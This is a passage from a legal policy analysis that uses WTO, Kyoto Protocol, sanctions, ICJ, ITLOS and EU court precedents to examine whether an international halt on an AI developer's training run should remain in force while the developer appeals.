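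The American steel tariffs of 2002 stayed in force while the United States appealed a ruling against them. On 5 March 2002, President George W. Bush announced tariffs of up to 30% on a wide range of imported steel, starting on 20 March, to give American steelmakers three years of protection. The European Union and seven other WTO members complained. A panel found against the United States in July 2003, the United States appealed in August, and the Appellate Body, the WTO's standing appeal court, upheld the central findings on 10 November. The EU had prepared retaliatory duties on about $2.2 billion of American goods, to start in mid-December. Bush lifted the tariffs on 4 December 2003.

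Tariffs that broke WTO rules therefore protected American steelmakers for more than 20 of the planned 36 months, and foreign exporters received nothing for the sales they lost. If an issuing body halted a developer on weak grounds and the review took equally long, the halt would last about fifteen times as long as the training left in the hypothetical run. The steel case also shows that a government may comply quickly once a ruling is final, especially if it faces a penalty for delay.

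Measures meant to protect health also stay in force while they are being challenged. The EU banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, and the United States and Canada won a WTO case against the ban in early 1998 because the EU had not based it on an adequate risk assessment. The EU kept the ban, and in 1999 the two countries got permission to retaliate. The EU could protect its consumers throughout the scientific dispute, and could continue after losing if it accepted trade retaliation. An AI treaty should not let the issuing body keep a halt in force after losing the final appeal, because there would then be little point in appealing.

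WTO practice gives only moderate support to keeping an AI halt in force. Governments were unlikely to let another state's accusation suspend their laws, so WTO rules leave a challenged measure in force during a dispute, whether it is a tariff meant to favor steelmakers or a genuine health measure. Those measures are also a state's own decisions, whereas an AI halt would be imposed by an international body and contested by a state or its developer. WTO members have tolerated one another's disputed measures for years, but this does not show that they would be as patient with an order from an international body.

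### Appeals into the void

A WTO panel's report does not become binding during an appeal, because the Dispute Settlement Body can't adopt it until the appeal ends. This mattered less while the Appellate Body was working, since it was supposed to finish within 90 days, although it often took longer in its later years.

The United States complained that the judges were exceeding their powers and blocked new appointments until the Appellate Body could no longer work. METI's *Developments around the WTO Appellate Body*, a Japanese government account, describes how members' terms ran out one after another from June 2017. By December 2019 only one member remained, and an appeal needs three. A losing state can still file what trade lawyers call an appeal "into the void", but its case waits indefinitely.

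World Trade Organization panels issued 25 reports from 2020 to the end of 2022, and Pahis finds that governments appealed 18 of them to an Appellate Body that could no longer hear cases. The state defending its measure filed 17 of the 18 appeals. A defending state gains by appealing because the ruling against it never becomes binding, while a losing complainant gains nothing from an appeal that no one will hear. Governments appealed about as often when the Appellate Body was working, but those appeals eventually ended. Members also brought fewer new disputes, about seven a year compared with an earlier average of 24, and Pahis thinks the lack of a working Appellate Body is almost certainly one reason.

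The Wikipedia article *Appellate Body* gives a total of 32 rulings by April 2025 and attributes it to the WTO. Its breakdown looks unreliable, since it lists only two of these appeals by the United States, while Pahis lists eight by the end of 2022. But the total is plausible, and governments have since added at least two more, for a total of at least 34 by December 2026.

The EU filed one of the new appeals in November 2025, after a panel ruled against its duties on Indonesian stainless steel. Indonesia called the move "appalling", according to The Jakarta Post's *EU appeals WTO ruling in Indonesia steel standoff* (2025), and then appealed parts of the same ruling. At a WTO meeting the following February, the EU (2026) pointed out that Indonesia had blocked an earlier dispute over raw materials in the same way. Both governments have therefore appealed into the void against each other.

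The United States filed the other appeal, against a ruling for China on tax credits under the Inflation Reduction Act, an American law that subsidises clean energy. Kanth (2026) reports in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* that the United States did so at the same meeting where it blocked new judges for the 95th time. The South Centre (2026), a research organisation of developing countries, concludes that the governments most eager to discipline other countries' subsidies can run prohibited ones themselves without meaningful consequence. In November 2026, 132 members supported the proposal to appoint judges, but it failed for the 102nd time.

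Under WTO practice, a contested measure stays in force, and an appeal suspends the ruling. If drafters copied only the first rule, the developer would stay halted until the reviewer ruled and could restart immediately if it won. If they also copied the second, the issuing body could lose before a tribunal, appeal to a higher chamber that had no judges, and keep the developer halted indefinitely.

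If an appeal automatically suspended the halt, a developer could file one while the court had no judges and train until some were appointed. Its own government would then have a reason to block appointments. If the halt stayed in force instead, the developer's foreign rivals would have that reason. Either rule can therefore be abused if one state can leave the court without judges.

A treaty could deal with this by letting judges stay in office until their successors arrive, or by making the first ruling final if nobody decides the appeal by a fixed date. WTO members have begun to discuss something similar, and on 27 October 2026 they held an information session that covered making panel reports final.

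Some members have also set up a substitute court by agreeing to send appeals to arbitrators chosen at random from a standing pool of ten. This scheme, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, had 62 members covering 60.4% of world trade in September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). Two appeals went to arbitration in 2022, one under the scheme and one under a separate agreement between the EU and Turkey, and the arbitrators decided both within 90 days.

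Pahis observes that states accept arbitration more easily before a dispute than during one, because once a dispute has begun, one side benefits from the deadlock. The parties to an AI treaty would therefore need to choose the reviewers before the first halt. Once a developer has had to stop, its competitors' governments may be in no hurry to agree on who should hear the appeal.

### Croatia's appeal under the Kyoto Protocol

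The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that capped the emissions of industrialised countries, is a closer precedent, because an international body made the decisions and they bound a state during its appeal. The draft text of the UN climate convention's *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2005) assigns compliance decisions to an enforcement branch of ten elected members. The branch can suspend a country's right to take part in international emissions trading.

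The country has 45 days to appeal to the annual meeting of all the parties, and it can appeal only on the ground that it was denied due process. The meeting needs a three-fourths majority to override the decision, and even then it must send the case back to the branch. The decision "shall stand pending the decision on appeal".

Croatia was the first country to use this procedure. Countries generally measured their cuts against their 1990 emissions. In 1990 Croatia was still part of Yugoslavia and got much of its electricity from plants in other Yugoslav republics, so the parties to the climate convention had let it raise its 1990 figure of 31.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent by 3.5 million tonnes. The enforcement branch decided that this permission did not apply under the Kyoto Protocol. On 26 November 2009 the branch found Croatia in breach and suspended it from the trading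 mechanisms.

Croatia appealed on 14 January 2010. It argued in its submission, reproduced in the UNFCCC's *Appeal by Croatia against a final decision of the enforcement branch* (2010), that Bulgaria, Hungary, Poland, Romania and Slovenia had received similar flexibility without objection. The parties discussed the appeal at their meeting late that year, did not finish, and put it on the agenda for the next meeting.

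*Procedural requirements and the scope and content of applicable law* (2011), a paper by the UNFCCC secretariat, identified the weakness in the procedure. The decision stands during the appeal, so a country needs a quick ruling, but the appeal body meets only once a year, and each postponement delays the ruling by another year.

The UNFCCC's *Withdrawal by Croatia of its appeal against a final decision* (2011) shows that Croatia dropped its appeal before the next meeting, in a letter that arrived on 4 August 2011. Croatia later accepted the expert reviewers' figures, and the enforcement branch restored its rights on 8 February 2012, according to the UNFCCC's *Decision under paragraph 2 of section X* (2012). The suspension had lasted more than 26 months.

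The rule did keep Croatia from trading on disputed figures while it contested them. But nobody decided whether the branch had treated Croatia unfairly, or even whether the procedure allowed this kind of appeal, since most of Croatia's arguments were about what the treaty meant. Croatia may have given up because its case was weak, or because waiting had become too expensive. A developer in the same position might also abandon a good appeal, probably much sooner, because its competitors would be training newer models while it waited.

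The drafters tried to make the first stage fast by giving the branch a shortened procedure for disputes about trading rights, with deadlines that add up to about 14 weeks. But they set no deadline for the ruling on appeal. An AI treaty that keeps halts in force during an appeal would need a deadline for that ruling most of all, and a reviewer that can meet at any time of year.

Another Kyoto provision worth copying lets a suspended country ask the branch at any time to restore its rights on the ground that it has fixed the problem. The branch must decide as soon as possible. Croatia got its rights back this way less than three months after asking, while its appeal had produced no result in almost 19 months. Similarly, a halted developer could offer to return to an earlier checkpoint and train without the data that worried the evaluators, and the issuing body could lift the halt on that condition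 while the appeal continued.

### Kadi's eleven years on a sanctions list

The most serious objection to keeping measures in force is that they can last for years on evidence no court has examined. This happened to Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman. In October 2001, a UN Security Council committee listed him as associated with Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda or the Taliban, which required every state to freeze his assets. The UN had no court where he could contest the listing, so that December he challenged the EU regulation that froze his assets in Europe.

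He lost at first instance in 2005. On appeal in September 2008, the EU's Court of Justice annulled the freeze as it applied to him, because the EU had neither told him the evidence against him nor given him a proper chance to answer it. The court left the freeze in force for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure. The European Commission sent him a short summary of reasons and listed him again in November. The EU's General Court annulled the new listing in September 2010, but the Commission, the Council of the EU and the United Kingdom appealed, and the freeze continued.

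The UN committee removed Kadi from its list in October 2012, after his assets had been frozen for almost eleven years. The Court of Justice dismissed the appeals the following July, finding that none of the allegations against him could justify the listing.

An issuing body could treat a developer in much the same way. It could rely on secret intelligence, lose in court because it had not disclosed enough, and issue a new halt a few weeks later with a slightly fuller explanation. Few companies could survive several such halts, even if they won every case in court.

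But automatic suspension would have been a poor solution to Kadi's problem. If filing a court action had suspended the freeze, a person on the list who really was financing terrorism could have emptied his accounts the day he filed. The Court of Justice delayed its own annulment in 2008 because an immediate one could have irreversibly damaged the sanctions by giving people time to move their money.

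Improving the review process helped more. In December 2009 the Security Council created an Ombudsperson, an independent official who reviews requests for removal from the list. Under a 2011 rule, a person the Ombudsperson recommends removing comes off the list after 60 days unless every committee member wants to keep the name or one of them refers the case to the Security Council. The committee removed Kadi after the Ombudsperson reviewed his request. The freeze stays in force during the review, but governments can no longer keep someone on the list just by failing to decide.

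A ruling in 60 days would still be too slow for a training run with 40 days left, but a ruling in 20 would limit the delay from a wrongful halt to roughly 20 days. That seems achievable when the dispute is about test results on a checkpoint that both sides already have. It would be harder if the developer wanted new tests, and a rushed reviewer might defer too readily to the issuing body.

The developer should therefore receive the evidence along with the order, so that it does not spend the 20 days finding out what it has to answer. The issuing body would have less excuse for secrecy than the governments in Kadi's case, because the developer already has the model and can repeat most of the tests itself. The treaty could also require new evidence before the issuing body halts the same run again after losing an appeal.

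## Interim orders by international courts

Whether a halt stays in force during an appeal matters less if a reviewer can rule within 20 days, but the main international courts take far longer. The Gambia accused Myanmar of genocide at the ICJ in November 2019, and the final judgment, which Cohen and Shany (2026) analyse in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, came only in 2026. International courts use provisional measures while a case is pending, and an AI treaty could rely on them too. Judges would then decide for each halt whether it stayed in force during the appeal.

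### What a state has to show

Article 41 of the ICJ's Statute lets the Court "indicate" provisional measures to preserve either party's rights if it considers that circumstances require them. Either state can request them at any stage of a case, and the request takes priority over the Court's other work. The judges normally hold a short hearing and decide later who is right.

The Statute says little more, so the Court has developed its own test. Saengkrai and Yüksel (2026), in *The LaGrand effect*, list five requirements that a request must now meet:

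- The Court must appear, on a first look, to have jurisdiction over the dispute (prima facie jurisdiction).
- The rights that the state wants to protect must be plausible.
- The measure it asks for must have a link to those rights.
- There must be a risk of irreparable prejudice, meaning damage to the rights that a final judgment could not repair.
- The matter must be urgent, so that the damage could really happen before the final ruling.

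Judges disagree most about plausibility. Beamguard explains in *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads* that when the Court introduced this requirement in 2009, the claimed right only had to be possible under the treaty. Since 2016 the judges have also looked at the evidence and asked whether a violation is likely. In a dispute over a training halt, judges taking the older approach would have to do little more than read the treaty, while the newer approach would require them to examine the test results within weeks.

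The ICJ considers what the requesting state stands to lose without an interim order. Unlike EU and national courts, it has no separate step for weighing that loss against the harm the order would do to the other side.

The International Court of Justice can order a state to stop an activity, preserve evidence or report on what it has done, and its order can differ from what was requested. In 2022 Ukraine asked the Court to order a stop to the military operations that Russia justified by alleging genocide, but the Court ordered Russia to suspend the whole invasion.

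For decades, lawyers disagreed about whether states had to obey these orders, partly because "indicate" sounds like advice. The LaGrand case settled the matter. Karl and Walter LaGrand were German brothers on death row in Arizona, and the American authorities had not told them of their right to contact a German consulate. Arizona executed Karl in February 1999. Germany went to the ICJ on 2 March, and the next day, without a hearing, the Court told the United States to take all measures at its disposal to keep Walter alive until the final ruling, but Arizona executed him that same day.

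In June 2001 the Court held that the United States had breached the order. According to the ICJ's *The Court finds that the United States has breached its obligations* (2001), this was the first time the Court had found such orders legally binding. It reasoned that it could not settle disputes by binding decisions if a party was free to destroy the disputed rights beforehand. A state that kept training in defiance of an interim order would therefore break international law, even if the halt later turned out to be wrongful.

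The LaGrand ruling seems to have changed both what states request and how the Court responds. Saengkrai and Yüksel coded every measure that states requested up to the end of 2024. After the ruling, states asked for more measures per request, and the Court granted fewer requests in full and more in part. The Court became noticeably stricter in disputes that involved neither an imminent threat to life nor active fighting.

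### How long an order takes

The Court can act within a day, as it did for Walter LaGrand, but it usually takes several weeks.

| Case | Request | Decision | Days | Did the Court order measures? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India v. Pakistan (a death sentence) | 8 May 2017 | 18 May 2017 | 10 | Yes |
| The Gambia v. Myanmar (genocide) | 11 November 2019 | 23 January 2020 | 73 | Yes |
| Ukraine v. Russia (the invasion) | 26 February 2022 | 16 March 2022 | 18 | Yes |
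| South Africa v. Israel (Gaza) | 29 December 2023 | 26 January 2024 | 28 | In part |
| Sudan v. United Arab Emirates (genocide) | 5 March 2025 | 5 May 2025 | 61 | No |
| Guyana v. Venezuela (disputed territory) | 6 March 2025 | 1 May 2025 | 56 | Yes |

The courts issued their fastest orders when someone was about to die or a war had just begun. Only three of the six orders would have come within the 40 days of training that the hypothetical developer has left.

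The International Court of Justice (ICJ) rejected Sudan's request for provisional measures against the United Arab Emirates because the UAE had joined the Genocide Convention without accepting its clause on the Court's jurisdiction. The ICJ's *The Court rejects Sudan's Request for the indication of provisional measures* (2025) announced that the judges had also removed the case from their list. If an AI treaty let members opt out of its court clause in the same way, some halts would have no judge to review them.

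### Suing an international body

A halted developer could not take its case to the ICJ, because Article 34 of the court's Statute allows only states to be parties. Its government could bring a case, but not against the body that issued the halt, since that body is not a state either. A treaty would have to provide another way to challenge the halt.

One solution is to make the case a dispute between governments. In the aviation appeals, the states on either side of a Council decision face each other at the ICJ, and the Council is not a party. This works when one government has complained about another. If the issuing body ordered the halt after its own inspections, there might be no obvious state to sue, and an interim order against some other government would not bind the body. The treaty would then have to name a state to defend the halt, and it would have to require the body to follow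 the court's rulings.

Another possibility is an advisory opinion, which certain international organs and agencies may request from the ICJ (ICJ, 2019). Such opinions do not normally bind anyone, but a treaty can make them binding, as a 1946 convention does for disputes between the UN and its members over immunity. The UN used this procedure in August 1998, when Malaysian courts were hearing defamation suits against one of its human rights experts, and received the opinion almost nine months later. The body that issued the halt would need the UN General Assembly's authorisation to request an opinion. The halted state would depend on that body to make the request, unless the treaty obliged it to. It is also doubtful whether the Court would order provisional measures in a procedure that has no parties.

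The third route is a court with its own rules on who may appear. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea created such a court, the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), for mining on the international seabed. Both states and mining companies can sue the International Seabed Authority (ISA), which licenses the companies, in this chamber.

A case from the summer of 2026 shows how a developer might fare there. Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI) had applied to extend its 15-year exploration contract, which was due to expire on 22 July. In March the Authority told the company it was looking into possible breaches of the contract and asked for information by the end of May. NORI replied that it could not answer properly without knowing the legal basis of the questions. On 5 June it asked the Chamber to suspend the inquiry until the final ruling.

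The Chamber applies nearly the same test as the ICJ, but Article 290 of the Convention allows provisional measures to prevent serious harm to the marine environment as well as to preserve the parties' rights. Judges can therefore protect something that belongs to neither party. A similar provision would be valuable in an AI treaty because its court could act to prevent serious harm to the public, such as a possible biological attack, without anyone having to present it as an injury to one state's legal rights.

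The parties in the NORI case argued mainly about whether the harm was irreparable. ITLOS's *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026) records the Authority's argument that any loss would be lost revenue, which is "amply suited to compensation". NORI answered that it wanted to protect its right to a fair procedure, which no payment could restore once the Authority had made up its mind. The Chamber agreed with NORI on this point. On 18 July, 43 days after the request, it unanimously ordered the Authority to respect due process and give NORI the information it needed to answer.

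But the judges let the inquiry continue. Hong (2026), in *Before Exploitation Begins*, observes that the orders preserve the Authority's supervisory role but regulate how the Authority carries it out. The Chamber could do little more, because Article 189 of the Convention bars it from reviewing how the Authority exercises its discretion. If an AI treaty copied that article, a court could check whether a halted developer had seen the evidence against it, but probably not whether the issuing body had judged the model's abilities correctly, which is the question most developers want answered.

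### Bombs, pulp mills, tuna and plutonium

International judges have several times had to decide whether a possibly dangerous activity could go on while scientists disagreed about it.

In May 1973 Australia and New Zealand asked the ICJ to stop France from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. France maintained that the fallout was too slight to hurt anyone and refused to take part in the case. On 22 June the Court voted eight to six to order France to avoid tests that deposited fallout on the two countries. It held that the evidence did not exclude the possibility of irreparable damage, but it did not find that the fallout was harmful. This low standard would help a government worried about an AI model.

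France tested again that July and August, withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in January 1974, and carried out another series of tests that summer. It then announced that all further tests would be underground. In December 1974 the Court held that these statements bound France and closed the case without deciding whether the tests had been lawful.

The Court was more demanding in 2006, when Argentina asked it to halt construction of two pulp mills on Uruguay's side of the river between the two countries. Argentina feared pollution and argued that the mills would be impossible to remove once built. The Court refused by fourteen votes to one. It saw no imminent threat from construction itself, and added that Uruguay was building at the risk of a final ruling against it.

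One company moved its project elsewhere, and the other opened its mill in November 2007. In 2010 the Court found that Uruguay had broken its duty to inform and notify Argentina before authorising the mills. It did not find that the mill had unlawfully polluted the river, and it decided that declaring the procedural breach was a sufficient remedy. The mill stayed open, so Uruguay lost very little by building at its own risk.

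A court could let a developer finish training on similar terms, but it would have to ensure that the developer risked a real loss. It could order in advance that if the developer loses, it must delete everything it has trained since day 60. In the invented run, that would waste up to 4 million chip-days. The condition would protect the public only if no copy of the weights had left the data centre before the deletion. A pulp mill doesn't raise this problem, because nobody can steal it and a judge can close it years after it opens.

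The clearest example of judges stopping an activity under scientific uncertainty is a dispute over southern bluefin tuna, a depleted species that Australia, New Zealand and Japan fished under agreed quotas. In 1998 Japan began catching more than its quota under an experimental programme, which it defended as research into whether the stock was recovering. Australia and New Zealand took the dispute to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) on 30 July 1999. On 27 August the Tribunal ordered all three countries to keep to their last agreed quotas. It allowed a country to fish experimentally only if the others agreed or if the catch counted against that country's own quota. The Tribunal said that it could not conclusively assess the scientific evidence, and that the parties should act with "prudence and caution" in the meantime.

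An AI developer could offer a defence like Japan's, claiming that it has to keep training a model to find out whether the model is dangerous. Under the Tribunal's approach, the developer would need either the other parties' agreement or enough unused training allowance to cover the research, and a halt would leave it no allowance.

The order lasted less than a year. ITLOS had made it on behalf of an arbitral tribunal that had not yet been formed, and in August 2000 the arbitrators concluded that they had no jurisdiction and revoked it. The quotas were also hard to police. A 2006 review of Japanese market data suggested that Japan's boats had for many years caught far more tuna than the country reported. Japan disputed the estimates but accepted a cut of about half in its quota from 2007. An order to keep a training run stopped would be just as hard to police without inspectors at the data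 centre.

In the MOX Plant case, ITLOS let a nuclear project go ahead. Britain had built a factory at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea, to make reactor fuel from plutonium and uranium, and planned to start it up around 20 December 2001. Ireland feared radioactive discharges and accidents at sea, and on 9 November it asked the Tribunal to suspend the plant's authorisation. Britain promised that the plant would cause no extra shipments of radioactive material before October 2002, and on 3 December the Tribunal decided that the situation was not urgent enough to block the start-up. It ordered the two governments to exchange information, monitor the risks and work out measures against pollution.

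The plant started on schedule. In a separate case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2006 that Ireland should not have taken the dispute outside the EU. The arbitration ended in 2008 without a decision on safety. Britain announced the plant's closure in 2011, for commercial reasons.

The Tribunal was willing to wait partly because its order only had to cover the few weeks until the arbitrators could take over. Even so, the MOX and Pulp Mills decisions suggest that judges hesitate to stop an expensive project when the worst danger lies in its later use. The duty to cooperate can still help. In a 2003 dispute between Malaysia and Singapore over land reclamation, ITLOS told them to set up a group of independent experts to study the effects, and the two governments settled after the group reported. Experts appointed by both sides could similarly test a day-60 checkpoint while training remained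 stopped.

### How often states comply

States have complied with the International Court of Justice's provisional measures about half the time since the LaGrand judgment in 2001. Beamguard cites this figure from a 2023 analysis by the lawyer Matei Alexianu and adds that the rate is falling. Völkerrechtsblog's *In the Public Eye* (2026) also puts non-compliance at around 50% of cases since 2001. States comply much more often with the Court's final judgments.

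The number of cases is small. Beamguard refers to 26 recent orders and attributes 15 of them to the UN Security Council's paralysis or lack of interest. If the compliance rate is based on roughly those 26, reclassifying one case would change it by about four percentage points. Compliance is also a matter of judgment when an order tells a state to "take all measures within its power", the wording used against both Myanmar and Israel. Vosloo's *State Compliance with Provisional Measures Orders of the ICJ* (2024) covers a longer period, from May 1947 to the end of 2023, using a dataset compiled from the Court's judgments. Those judgments are an incomplete record of compliance because some cases end before the Court comments on it.

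Wars and territorial disputes heavily influence these figures. Russia did not stop its invasion. Venezuela rejected the May 2025 order not to hold elections in territory it disputes with Guyana, and held them later that month. Magliveras (2025) reports that it also declared it would never recognise the Court's jurisdiction. Pakistan, by contrast, did not execute the Indian prisoner whose case took the Court ten days. A government that regards its leading AI project as a matter of national survival might behave more like Russia than Pakistan.

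The International Court of Justice cannot force states to obey its interim orders. It can refer disobedience to the Security Council, but the United States and China both have a veto there, and their developers are the ones an AI halt would be most likely to affect.

A state that disobeys an interim order can still face consequences. Alexianu (2024), in *Why the ICJ's Provisional Measures Matter Even if Israel Doesn't Immediately Comply*, argues that an order gives other governments and domestic courts grounds to put pressure on the state, for example by restricting arms transfers. Countries that make advanced chips, or the machines to produce them, could similarly use an order against a training run as grounds to restrict exports. This would slow the developer's next run more than the current one, for which it already has the chips.

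According to Völkerrechtsblog, states comply with the Court's reporting duties 100% of the time. Myanmar submitted twelve reports on its treatment of the Rohingya minority, totalling almost 1,600 pages, which the Court published in January 2026. Since February, the Court has normally had to publish such reports, though it can decide otherwise if a party objects. But Myanmar is also a standard example of a state disobeying the substance of an order, so a government's own reports would be weak evidence that training had stopped.

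### The test applied to the 100-day run

Suppose a treaty lets the ICJ, or a court that applies the same test, review halts, and keeps each halt in force unless the court orders otherwise. On day 60, the halted state asks the court to let its developer finish the training run.

A state's request to let the training run continue during the appeal would probably meet most of the requirements for an interim order. The treaty gives the court jurisdiction. It presumably also allows training below the trigger level, and the state's claim to be below that level is plausible because the test results are open to dispute. Letting the run continue would protect that right, and the developer loses time every day the halt stays in force.

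Irreparable prejudice would be much harder to show. The developer still has its checkpoint, and most of its loss is idle chips and delayed sales. When Iran asked the ICJ to suspend renewed American sanctions in 2018, the Court required exemptions for medicine, food and aircraft safety, and left the rest in place. The state could argue that its developer would permanently lose its position to competitors. That argument is serious if only this developer has had to stop, but weak if the halt also covers its rivals. The Court's stricter approach to disputes with no threat to life would also count against the request.

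So the halt would probably stay in force, but the state might get narrower protection. A court could follow the NORI order and make the issuing body hand over its evidence. It could also protect the checkpoint, much as the ICJ in 2014 ordered Australia to keep under seal the documents it had seized from a lawyer for Timor-Leste, which Australia returned the following year. Leaked weights would be at least as hard to recover as leaked legal advice. If the court took 43 days, as in the NORI case, and lifted the halt, the developer would restart on day 103 and finish on day 143. If the developer had to wait for the final ruling, it would finish on day 190.

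If the appeal has automatically suspended the halt, a neighbouring state can ask the court to stop the training again without proving that it is in particular danger. *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma* (Garay, Hathaway and Zhang, 2026) explains that in The Gambia v. Myanmar, the International Court of Justice accepted that a state can enforce obligations owed to all the parties to a treaty. The trigger finding would make the neighbouring state's claim plausible, and deaths from a biological weapon are irreparable.

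But the developer's government could argue, like Uruguay, that building something is different from operating it, and promise, like Britain, to do nothing risky before the ruling. A court might well accept a promise not to release the model. To refuse it, the judges would have to believe that the finished weights were dangerous even without a release, because someone could steal them or the company could use them internally. Under the 1973 order's wording, a possibility of irreparable damage might be enough for an interim order. The current test requires a real and imminent risk, which the neighbouring state could easily fail to prove even if the halt was justified.

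The court might therefore refuse both requests on the same evidence, so that the halt would stay in force under one treaty while training continued under the other. Interim relief would correct some clear mistakes, but the choice of starting rule would determine the outcome in most cases.

The neighbouring state also has very little time. An order that took 43 days would come three days after the run had finished. An order made as quickly as the one in Ukraine's case would come on day 78, with 22 days of training left.

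Before the ICJ or ITLOS decides a request for an interim order, its president can call on the parties to do nothing that would defeat a later order. In the NORI case, the company wanted protection from the inquiry and formally requested such a direction. The president of the Chamber issued one on 29 June, the day the request arrived. The Authority considered the wording so broad that it stopped work on NORI's own application for an extension, three weeks before the contract expired.

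A treaty could avoid that confusion by specifying what must stop. If a state asks the court to keep the training halted, the chips could stay idle from the time of the request until the court rules on it, while evaluators keep testing the checkpoint.

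## Suspension orders by EU and national courts

Courts in the EU and the United States decide requests to suspend official orders far more often than the ICJ or ITLOS does, and they compare what each side would lose. In both systems an order normally stays in force unless a judge suspends it.

### Articles 278 and 279

Under Article 278 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a court action does not automatically suspend the contested act, but the Court can suspend it if circumstances require (Official Journal of the European Union, *Article 278 (ex Article 242 TEC)*, 2016). Lexgo's *EU General Court suspends State aid recovery* traces this rule to a presumption that the acts of EU institutions are lawful. Article 279 lets the Court order any other interim measure it considers necessary.

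To get a suspension, a company has to show a prima facie case, meaning at least one argument too serious for the judge to dismiss without a full examination. A developer that disputed the results of a capability test could probably do this. The company also has to show urgency, meaning that it would probably suffer serious and irreparable harm before the final ruling. If it shows both, the judge weighs the harm from suspending the decision against the harm from leaving it in force.

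Many companies fail to show urgency, because EU judges seldom treat financial loss as irreparable. A company that wins its case can, at least in principle, claim damages from the EU. The judges make an exception if the loss would threaten the company's survival before the ruling, or if the company would lose a large share of its market and could not win it back. They usually consider the resources of the whole corporate group, so a subsidiary with a rich parent will rarely qualify.

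Some applicants succeed. Lexgo describes a case in which the General Court suspended an order to recover about €4.1 million in state aid from a Spanish football club. A start-up whose only project was the halted training run would similarly have a better chance than Google. *The availability of interim measures before the General Court*, an article in the *Common Market Law Review*, describes suspension as an exception with strict conditions but finds that the EU courts have recently interpreted those conditions more flexibly.

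A single judge normally decides whether to suspend an EU decision. Companies sue in the General Court, whose president rules on interim relief, and the losing side can appeal to the vice-president of the Court of Justice. In an urgent case, the president can suspend a decision before the other side has replied, and can change or cancel the suspension later.

The EU's Court of Justice can act within days when the damage is physical and permanent. In July 2017 the Commission asked it to stop Poland from logging in Białowieża, one of Europe's last primeval forests. The Court's vice-president ordered a provisional stop a week later, since a final ruling could not undo the loss of old trees. The Commission complained that the logging continued, and in November the Court threatened Poland with a penalty of at least €100,000 a day. In April 2018 it ruled that Poland had broken EU law.

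If an appeal had suspended a training halt, the issuing body could use a power like this to have the run stopped again. But a penalty of €100,000 a day would not deter the developer in the hypothetical run, because renting 100,000 advanced chips probably costs several million dollars a day.

EU law also deals sensibly with second appeals. If the General Court annuls a decision addressed to one company, the annulment takes effect even if the Commission appeals. But a regulation that the court annuls stays in force until the appeal is over, which is why Yassin Kadi's assets remained frozen after he won in 2010. Under the rule for individual decisions, a developer that won at first instance could resume training immediately, and the issuing body would have to ask a judge to halt the training again.

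### Pfizer, Amazon and ByteDance

In December 1998 the EU banned four antibiotics that farmers added to animal feed to make livestock grow faster. Governments feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance on to bacteria that infect people. Pfizer, the only producer of one of the four, virginiamycin, sued in January 1999 and asked the court to suspend the ban (Pfizer Animal Health v Council, T-13/99 R). It could cite the EU's own scientific committee, which had found no immediate risk to public health from virginiamycin in Denmark, the country that had first raised the concern.

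On 30 June 1999, the day before the ban took full effect, the president refused to suspend it. He found that Pfizer's losses were financial and did not threaten its survival. He also held that public health should take precedence over a company's economic interests, even though scientists still disagreed about how serious the risk was. Pfizer's appeal failed that November.

In September 2002 the court upheld the ban itself. It held that the authorities could act before they had conclusive evidence of a risk, as long as they relied on more than conjecture.

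The virginiamycin case is probably the best EU precedent for leaving a halt in force while experts dispute the finding that triggered it. The argument for keeping a training halt in force would be somewhat stronger than it was for the virginiamycin ban, because a few more months of virginiamycin would have added only a little to decades of use, while 40 more days of training would complete the model. But the ban had been in force for 38 months when the court ruled, and Pfizer had other products to sell in the meantime.

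Amazon won a suspension in a case about the Digital Services Act, but later lost it. In April 2023 the Commission designated Amazon's online store a very large online platform under the Act. *Amazon v DSA* (Lemoine, 2023) describes the court challenge to that decision as one of the first under the law. The designation required Amazon to publish an archive of the advertisements it carried and to offer customers at least one set of recommendations not based on profiling. In July Amazon asked the General Court to suspend both duties.

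On 27 September the president suspended the duty to publish the archive but not the duty about recommendations, as Wolters Kluwer's *Amazon's Interim Relief to Suspend Obligations on Online Advertising Transparency* explains. Amazon considered some of the information in the archive confidential, and winning the case later would not undo its disclosure to competitors. Foo (2023), in *Amazon wins court backing for now against EU tech rules' ad clause*, quotes the court's view that the suspension meant only "maintaining the status quo for a limited period".

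The Commission appealed, and the vice-president of the Court of Justice set the suspension aside on 27 March 2024 (C-639/23 P(R)). According to Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice rejects Amazon's request to suspend its obligation*, the Commission had not had a chance to answer Amazon's arguments. The vice-president then decided the request himself and refused it, although he accepted that Amazon had a serious argument and would probably suffer irreparable harm. A suspension could have delayed the law's full effect for years, whereas publishing the archive did not endanger Amazon's existence or long-term development.

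A halted developer could lose in the same way. Even if it proved that it would permanently fall behind its competitors, a judge could decide that the public's interest in preventing a dangerous model mattered more.

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, failed at an earlier step. In September 2023 the Commission designated it a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms use data and treat other businesses. ByteDance sued in November and argued that the law would force it to disclose strategic information about how TikTok profiles its users. On 9 February 2024 the president of the General Court refused a suspension (T-1077/23 R) because ByteDance had not shown that there was a real risk of disclosure or that disclosure would cause serious and irreparable harm.

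The General Court then handled the main case under an expedited procedure and dismissed it on 17 July 2024, eight months after ByteDance filed it. The court took more than two years to dismiss Amazon's challenge, which it did in November 2025. Eight months is fast for such a case, but it is six times as long as the training left in the invented run.

All three companies eventually lost their main cases in the General Court, so the refusals did not leave any of them bound for years by a decision that the court later annulled. Three cases are too few to show how often that happens.

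### What the EU AI Act lets the Commission order

The AI Act is the EU law most likely to produce such a dispute over an AI model. Article 93 lets the Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties under the Act, to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission's AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

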